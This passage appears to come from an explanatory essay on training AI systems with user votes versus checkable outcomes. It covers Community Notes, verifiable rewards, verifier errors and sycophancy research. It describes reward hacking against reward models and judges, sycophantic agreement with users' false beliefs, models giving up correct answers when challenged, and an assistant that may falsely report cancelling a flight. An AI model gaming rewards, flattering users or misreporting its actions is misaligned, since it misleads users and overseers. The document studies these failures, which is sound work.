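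Community Notes is particularly weak on political claims. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, looked for posts with false claims about the November 2026 midterms. Only 13 of the posts it identified had a note, and 93.1% of the false claims went unflagged. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state governor and law enforcement disputed it, and people and AI systems wrote notes, but no note got enough support across viewpoints. This caution is partly deliberate, because Wojcik and colleagues wanted to avoid showing bad notes, even if that meant missing good ones.

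Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes that X has already published. Applied to past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. Raters X had selected at random found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's method published. The rule would also have made manipulation easier in one respect, since five established accounts could push through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under the current method.

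AI has made writing notes much faster. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025, and by September 2026 the number of notes it published per day had risen by 86%. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. People still rate every note, but the AI writer learns from those ratings, and it drops drafts and deletes notes that it expects raters to reject. It is therefore another system that learns from user feedback, and it learns which notes people will approve.

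### Agreement is not truth

Approval from both camps is good evidence against partisan bias, but much weaker evidence that a note is true. If Democrats and Republicans both believe that rabbits are rodents, a note making that claim has no partisan support for the model to remove, and it can score as well as note B. A true note can also fail because one camp dislikes its conclusion. The method corrects only for disagreements it measures, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still places everyone on a single scale. A note could appeal to both sides of the main political divide and still be biased in a way this scale misses, perhaps in favor of one country or religion.

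Since September 2022, X has also raised or lowered contributors' standing according to whether their ratings match the final result, and contributors need enough standing to write notes. This rule has a weakness similar to that of peer prediction, because a rater can do well by guessing what others will say. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that the remaining minority raters moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so other changes may explain part of this. Still, existing raters shifted more than people who joined after the change, which fits the idea that the new rule encouraged conformity.

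Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest judging raters by how consistent they are once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and how generously they rate. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority could then keep their influence, which would protect useful dissent. But a person can also be consistently wrong, so agreement among raters would still not establish that something is true.

### Answers that nobody gave

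All these methods select from the answers that people supply. The right answer is always one of the options on a yes/no question, but it may be missing from the answers to an open question. If a system asks which order rabbits belong to and every player writes "rodents", no voting rule can return "lagomorphs". Similarly, no note can appear on X until somebody writes it.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often language models produce a right answer that is outvoted by a wrong one. They tested three openly available models on 150 questions from mathematics competitions, sampling 16 answers per question from the same model. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7% of cases, so a perfect selection rule could have gained at most 9.3 percentage points. When the most common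 answer was wrong, the right one was present only 43% of the time. People may well give more varied answers than repeated samples from one model, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for human crowds.

Asking the same model to reason again rarely changed the result. Ma and Zhang also had the models write eight programs to solve each question, and replaced the original when at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. The gain was small, but running a program can produce a correct answer that none of the original 16 responses contained.

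## The view that systems should learn from outcomes instead of opinions

Some researchers want systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions and from tests that don't depend on people's opinions, such as running a program to check an answer. Their reason is that no method of combining opinions can supply knowledge that nobody has.

### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for learning from outcomes in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, as when an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. If the assistant finds a better treatment that experts undervalue, they will keep marking it down, and the assistant will learn to stop suggesting it. Silver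 and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Asking more experts doesn't help if they all share the same assumptions. In their example, a system that learned physics from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained events by spirits.

They propose *grounded* rewards instead, which come from the environment after the system has acted. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design system from measurements of the materials' strength.

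Users still have two roles. They can report consequences, such as whether a cake was tasty or how bad a headache is. Someone who has eaten the cake knows how it tastes better than an expert who has only read the recipe. Users also choose the goal and correct how the system measures it. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and if the user is unhappy with the results, the system changes the mix. Silver and Sutton think that a small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of learning. They admit that this approach doesn't guarantee a good match with what people want, and that systems acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

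The argument works only when the outcome depends on the truth. In 20Q, the program either guesses the object or fails, but when players think rabbits are rodents, it guesses more rabbits correctly by classifying them as rodents too. A program that learned only from wins and losses would keep the error. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals even includes likes, sales and visits, which a popular falsehood can also attract.

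### Training on answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer within seconds. Developers use this in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. An early public example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the following steps:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as a competition problem, and writes 16 solutions.
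2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. If the task is to write code, it runs the code on test cases. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

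Suppose only one of the 16 solutions is right. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the right solution scores 3.87 and each wrong one scores −0.26. A majority vote would discard the right answer, but this method gives it the most weight in training. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already finds the right answer sometimes.

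This training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had shown the model how to solve the problems. But it got only 30.3% on SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult test of short factual questions, so a model can be very good at checkable mathematics and still get many facts wrong.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and code because it had found that models learn to exploit them, getting high scores without doing the task well (*reward hacking*). For writing and general conversation, it had no reliable check, so it used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. During that stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Accuracy on the mathematics competition barely changed, from 78.1% to 79.8%.

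A proof checker is stricter than an answer key because it tests every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software can check them. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and, according to Silver and Sutton, produced a hundred million more. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad (Nature Asia, 2025).

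By 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had not. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results, released as 722 papers according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One paper contains a proposed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code published with it proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company trained the model, so we can't tell from the results how much checkable rewards contributed. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in mathematics and coding, where computers can check solutions automatically, to reinforcement learning.

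### When the check is wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists factual questions among the subjects suited to learning from outcomes, with a database lookup as the check. Today a lookup would correct 20Q's belief that rabbits are rodents, but before 1912 a zoology textbook would have confirmed it.

Checks also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such failures. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit, four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the right one. Tests of code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks in a well-known programming benchmark, an attacker found a known-wrong solution that passed the tests.

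How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a check accepts a wrong answer and ρ₋ the probability that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, they multiply the average learning signal by

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. If the check is a player who is wrong 60% of the time, J is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and training moves the model away from the truth.

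Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and final accuracy in mathematics fell only from 75.85% to 72.02%, although another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, as they do across a crowd of users, but a systematic error that the model can learn to trigger is much worse because more training strengthens it. When a check wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks dropped from 85.6% to 0.6%.

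Better checks can close some of these gaps. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, whereas formal verification covers all of them. But somebody has to write down what the program should do, and that description can be wrong. Xena gives an example from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The software would reject any proof of this false version, but it can't detect that the author meant something else. Similarly, of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could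 easily have assumed so.

### Known questions among unknown ones

When checking every answer is impractical, a system can mix in a few questions with known answers and use them to decide which users to trust. These questions measure users' accuracy directly, whereas Dawid and Skene's method estimates it from users' agreement with one another.

The best-known example is the system that von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) describe in *reCAPTCHA*. Many websites ask visitors to type distorted text to show that they are human, and reCAPTCHA used this effort to transcribe old books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page, and the system picked out the words that they read differently or that were not in a dictionary. It showed a visitor one of these words next to a control word with a known reading, without saying which was which. If the visitor typed the control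 word correctly, the system counted the other answer as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and a reading needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two people and one program agreeing was therefore enough, and about 68% of the words needed only two human answers.

To test reCAPTCHA, the researchers had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles containing 24,080 words. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for standard text recognition. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors, and the professionals' transcript originally contained 189. The researchers rechecked the transcript only where it differed from reCAPTCHA's version, so they would have missed any word that both had misread in the same way. reCAPTCHA's true accuracy may therefore be slightly lower.

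The control words also depended partly on users. An unknown word became a control word when its first three human readings matched and differed from both programs' readings. If the first three people had read a smudged "corner" as "comer", later visitors who read it correctly would have failed the test. This was probably rare, because most people can read a printed word and their typing mistakes differ. Three people are much more likely to give the same wrong answer to a question about rabbits.

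The value of known questions follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of a system's users are careful and answer 95% of yes/no questions correctly, while the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. Each known question that a user gets right multiplies the odds that the user is careful by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After five right answers, the odds are 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. The chance that this user's next answer is right is then

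0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.93,

compared with 0.725 for a user the system knows nothing about.

This assumes that careful users do equally well on the unknown questions. The table also shows results for harder questions, where careful users get 60% right, and for questions that involve a misconception, where they get 35% right. Guessers are right half the time in every case.

| Known questions passed | Equally easy | Harder | Misconception |
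|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 58.7% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 59.6% | 35.6% |

With harder questions, the test still picks out the careful users, but the system trusts them far too much. When a question involves a misconception, the test makes the answers worse, because careful users remember what they learned, including the mistake. Removing the guessers therefore leaves a larger share of people who will confidently say that a rabbit is a rodent.

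The remedy is to choose the known questions at random from those users will face, and to have experts answer them. Checking all ten million of 20Q's associations is impractical, but at a minute each, one person could check a random sample of 400 in less than seven hours. If 20 of the 400 were wrong, the error rate for the whole table would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The sample would also include misconceptions roughly as often as the table does, so it would give a fairer estimate of how far to trust each user. It wouldn't identify the wrong entries in the rest of the table, but if most of the errors it found were about animal classification, the experts would know where to look next.

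### Questions without a check

Many questions people ask a chat assistant have no answer key, and experts may need hours to judge a single response, so developers often use another language model as the judge. This brings back the weaknesses of a reward model. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve a response consisting only of a colon, and that in one training run 94% of outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a "reliability cliff", a sharp fall in agreement with the ground truth once a computer can no longer check the reward mechanically.

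Models are still weaker on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and that staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considered none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

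Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. He argues that tasks differ only in how hard they are to check, that skills carry over from the easily checked ones, and that AI is just a couple of years behind on the rest. He may well be right about the pace. But if everything a system has read contains the same mistake, better reasoning won't reveal which of its beliefs are false, and it still needs some way to check them against the facts.

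Some facts are about the user. If someone asks for a friendlier email, only that person knows whether the new version is what they had in mind, so no test suite can replace their answer. But a single thumbs-up can mean that the tone was right, that the facts seemed right, or both. A developer could ask the user about tone and check the facts separately, much as DeepSeek used preferences for conversation and answer keys for mathematics.

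A system that gives advice can wait for the result. A tutor's explanation may seem clear and still leave the student unable to pass an exam, so the exam is a better test than the student's first impression. But outcomes are slow and noisy. If a better explanation raises the pass rate from 60% to 65%, a developer would need about 1,500 students for each explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. And if the tutor learns from exam results alone, it may do best by drilling students on past papers.

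Outcomes can also be missing for the cases that matter. If a triage program classifies a patient's symptoms as indigestion and sends the patient home, the hospital may never run the test that would have shown a heart attack. The program then learns only from the patients it admitted, not from those it wrongly sent home. Following up a random sample of the patients sent home would uncover some of these mistakes, and doctors could test a few of those patients immediately instead of waiting to see who falls ill.

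## Whether users reward agreement over accuracy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

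The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode therefore suggests that training on votes can contribute to sycophancy, but it can't show how much the votes contributed in this case.

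Changes that each look harmless could add up to this. Suppose a response that corrects the user scores 0.5 points higher than one that agrees, and three changes each reduce this lead by 0.2. After any one change, the correction still scores 0.3 higher. After all three, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and a developer who tested the changes one at a time would have missed the reversal.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.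 Its A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, so they partly measured the model by a signal it had been trained on. 20Q's success rate has the same weakness, since it rises when the program shares its players' mistakes.

### How training amplifies a preference

Researchers had long suspected that people's preferences encourage sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. The study showed that this preference existed, but it did not establish when training would make an assistant habitually agree with users.

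Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out mathematically. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model they started with, the base model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response y with probability

(base probability of y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for that response, β is how hard the developers push for reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

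Suppose a user writes that rabbits are rodents, and the base model has only two possible responses. It agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, its reward is higher than the correction's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β. If 60% prefer the correction, training divides the odds by the same factor. The table gives the share of responses that agree with the user after training.

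| β | 60% of raters prefer agreement | 60% of raters prefer the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

The same pressure that makes one model sycophantic makes the other more truthful.

With many possible responses, agreement with false beliefs rises exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight exp(βr) among the base model's responses. For responses that either agree or correct, this means that the agreeing ones must have the higher average weight. If p is the share of base responses that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the change in the share is

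p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the example with β = 1, setting the correction's reward to zero gives m₁ = 1.5, m₀ = 1 and Z = 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5/1.15, or about 0.09, so agreement rises from 30% to 39%.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the type of response with the higher average reward also has the higher average weight. Weak training therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. With stronger training, responses with exceptionally high rewards matter more. Suppose half the base responses agree and earn 1 point each, and the other half are corrections. Of the corrections, 90% earn nothing and 10%, which are unusually well written, earn 3 points, for an average of 0.3. Agreement rises from 50% to 55% at β = 0.5 but falls to 15% at β = 2, where the well-written corrections have most of the weight.

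The factor p(1 − p) is small for a model that almost never agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base model is largely protected, but this seems to hold only under moderate pressure. If the base model in the rabbit example agreed only 1% of the time, a 60% preference for agreement would raise that rate to 1.5% at β = 1 and to 37% at β = 10.

### How often the reward favours agreement

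To measure how common this bias is, the same researchers took factual questions and added either a user's doubtful suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

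They then had another model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. If a model agrees with the user 30% of the time and agreement always scores higher, the best of eight responses agrees 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, of the time. If correcting the user always scores higher, the best of eight agrees only when all eight do, which happens less than once in 10,000 times.

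The 30–40% figure is rough. The researchers produced the two sets of responses by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the reward models may partly have responded to an encouraging style. The reward models were also small, with at most about seven billion parameters. One of the example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that does little harm. The test of selection is more convincing, because the tilt measured on one model's responses correctly predicted which way another model's responses would move.

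*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded responses in three public datasets of people's choices by how far they agreed with the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains choices by paid crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on an open website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

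| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People in these data lean only slightly towards agreement, and often in cases where the user was right. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When ties are excluded, people preferred the more agreeable response in about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

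A reward model trained on many examples of approving responses to accurate claims may learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong. Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't prevent this, because if raters reward agreement with whatever the user has just said, a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with one person that a policy works and with the next that it doesn't.

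Agreement can win most comparisons and still be discouraged by training, because the standard reward model averages log-odds. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward relative to the correction is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak training would reduce agreement.

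### When the person who asked also votes

A rater might prefer a response that agrees with the user because it is kind to the user, or because the rater holds the same belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. The conjecture is especially relevant to thumbs-up buttons, since the person pressing one is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt.

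Suppose people choose the response that matches their own belief 80% of the time. Someone who writes "Since rabbits are rodents, what should I feed mine?" presumably believes that rabbits are rodents, so if the people who write such prompts also rate the responses, they prefer agreement 80% of the time. If 60% of the public shares the belief, independent raters prefer agreement 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time, so the reward still favours the wrong answer. If only 10% share it, they prefer agreement 26% of the time, and the reward favours the correction. Independent raters would therefore help a great deal with unusual mistakes but very little with common ones.

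No one seems to have published a direct test of the conjecture since. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared provide only mixed, indirect evidence. On invalid moral claims, the preference for agreement was by far the strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. Across all claims, however, the preference was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers were only supposed to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses. Researchers could run a proper test without much difficulty by having both the people who wrote the requests and strangers rate the same pairs of responses, then training a reward model on each group's ratings.

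### A penalty on agreement

If the raters can't be changed, developers can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the rabbit example, where 60% of raters prefer agreement, λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. That exactly cancels the advantage of the agreeing response, so agreement stays at 30% however hard the developers train. They prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have given, so it disturbs other learned behaviour as little as possible. It doesn't remove the 30% that was there at the start.

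They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Agreement is hard to measure reliably because users often only imply what they believe, and a response can endorse a belief through what it leaves out.

Penalizing agreement can do little good if the detector misses some of it. Suppose that it catches 80% of the agreeing responses in the rabbit example and misses the rest because they are subtler. Before training, 24% of responses are detectable agreement, 6% are undetectable agreement and 70% are corrections. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of undetectable agreement relative to corrections by 58, and 84% of the trained model's responses agree with the user, compared with 96% without any penalty. A bigger penalty hardly helps, because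 even if it eliminated every detectable case, 83% of responses would still agree. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which builds rewards from explicit criteria, similarly reports that even a large penalty can favor the more sycophantic response if the grader has scored that response's sycophancy too low.

To apply the penalty, developers also need to know which of a user's beliefs are false. If they penalised all agreement, the model would learn to contradict users who are right. They can start with questions that have an answer key and hope that what the model learns carries over to other questions, but they still need the ground truth for at least some of what users say.

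Sycophancy is easier to detect than to correct. *From Constitutions to Control* compares the ratings that the same content receives when the user approves of it and when the user disapproves. A consistent difference is a sign of sycophancy, and the check doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It would miss an ordinary misconception, such as when a reward model rates "rabbits are rodents" highly whatever the user thinks.

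### Vote prediction in a commercial product

Meta ran into these problems while developing chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model. Meta's main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, but the team also built models to predict how users would react, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions agreed well with the annotators' preferences about which versions were better. But the team judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

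People often voted on the final answer but not on an early clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. They also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative votes was different in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so a predictor could score well by identifying the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response. The predictors also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier on.

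The timing of votes can create a reward for flattery even if nobody likes being flattered. Suppose a conversation has ten responses, and users give a thumbs-up to 10% of final responses and 2% of the others, regardless of content. If 60% of final responses include a compliment, compared with 5% of the others, then users approve 6.6% of responses with compliments and 2.4% of those without. A model trained to predict approval from the text alone would therefore predict nearly triple the approval rate for responses with compliments, and training a system on those predictions would teach it to add compliments throughout the conversation.

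Meta kept two of the predictors, those for thumbs-ups and for continued conversation, to help rank responses. The team generated several responses to a prompt and used the highest-scoring one as an example for later training if its score was high enough. This method limits the damage from a faulty score, because choosing the best of eight responses can make any type of response at most eight times as common. A kind of flattery that appears 1% of the time, for example, can't exceed 8% in the selected examples. Direct training at high β has no such limit. But the limit applies only to a single round of selection, so a company that repeats the process with every version could still accumulate a bias.

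The team's own annotator-based reward was also prone to over-optimisation. In version 12, a reward model scored the new model's responses above the old one's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. Meta afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. The report is good evidence about how votes mislead training, but it is poor evidence about factual accuracy because all these results concern engagement, which was the product's goal.

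### Sycophancy from other sources

Models are often sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences, so votes can't be the whole explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three openly documented model families through training. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, models scored at least 92% as high after fine-tuning as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

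This fits the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training always causes sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred responses were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during a final stage of training on checkable answers, so replacing votes with such checks doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

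The evidence has two important limitations. The models had only three to eight billion parameters, and many of the example answers used to fine-tune them came from other companies' models. Those other models had already been trained on people's preferences, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from those preferences.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins. Base models already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version gave up correct answers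 more readily than the base models did. If the user also named a wrong alternative, the later versions switched to it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

This second behaviour was present straight after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in one model family and increased it in another. Yao and colleagues also point out that a model that rarely changes its answer may simply be more confident. If a user's suggestion reduces the lead of the model's answer by 2 points, an answer ahead by 4 survives and one ahead by 1 doesn't, although the user has influenced both equally. A more confident model is also less likely to change a wrong answer when the user is right.

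Developers can introduce sycophancy through the personality they choose. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when a language model did the judging. They had one model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rules rewarded responses that validated the user's views, and the social harmony rules favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained on rules that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for rules that emphasised their opposites. The researchers had picked these values because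 they expected a problem, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Sycophancy can also increase after training has finished. The same study gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message, as an assistant with memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the user's profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real use is uncertain, but the result makes OpenAI's remark about memory more plausible. A company would still have to test for this effect even if it removed every vote from its training data.

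### Votes as one signal among several

It is reasonable to reply that votes still have some value. OpenAI described them as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and Meta kept its vote predictions for ranking. Users notice problems that no answer key covers, such as unhelpful refusals, tiresome formatting and answers to the wrong question. On this view, the mistake in April 2025 was to give votes too much influence.

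A simple calculation partly supports the reply. Suppose a primary signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, while votes score agreement 1.5 points above corrections. With 20% of the weight on votes, corrections lead by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. The two tie when votes have 40% of the weight, and agreement leads above that. A developer who knew these numbers could keep the weight on votes below 40%.

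A weight on votes that is safe for one question may not be safe for another, though. If someone asks whether to leave their job and makes clear that they want to, a signal based on factual accuracy may score encouragement and caution equally. Votes then decide the direction of training even with 5% of the weight, and strong enough training will push the system all the way in that direction. OpenAI's account fits this worry, since the company said it had not focused enough on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

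Using votes to find responses to check is safer than using them directly as a reward. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 responses contain a factual error, and that users give a thumbs-down to 10% of these and 1% of the others. Of the 1,450 responses with a thumbs-down, 500 contain an error, or 34%, so a reviewer who checks these first finds mistakes about seven times as fast as one who picks responses at random. The other 950 will include some accurate corrections that annoyed the user. A reviewer with a reference book can recognise these, whereas a reward based directly on the votes would train the model to stop making them. The remaining 4,500 responses with errors got no thumbs-down, and users thanked the assistant for some of them.

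## Whether users can tell that an answer was wrong

A customer asks an airline's chat assistant to cancel a flight. The assistant replies that it has done so, and the customer thanks it and leaves. If the booking still exists, the thanks is sincere but mistaken, and the customer can't tell because they can't see the airline's database.

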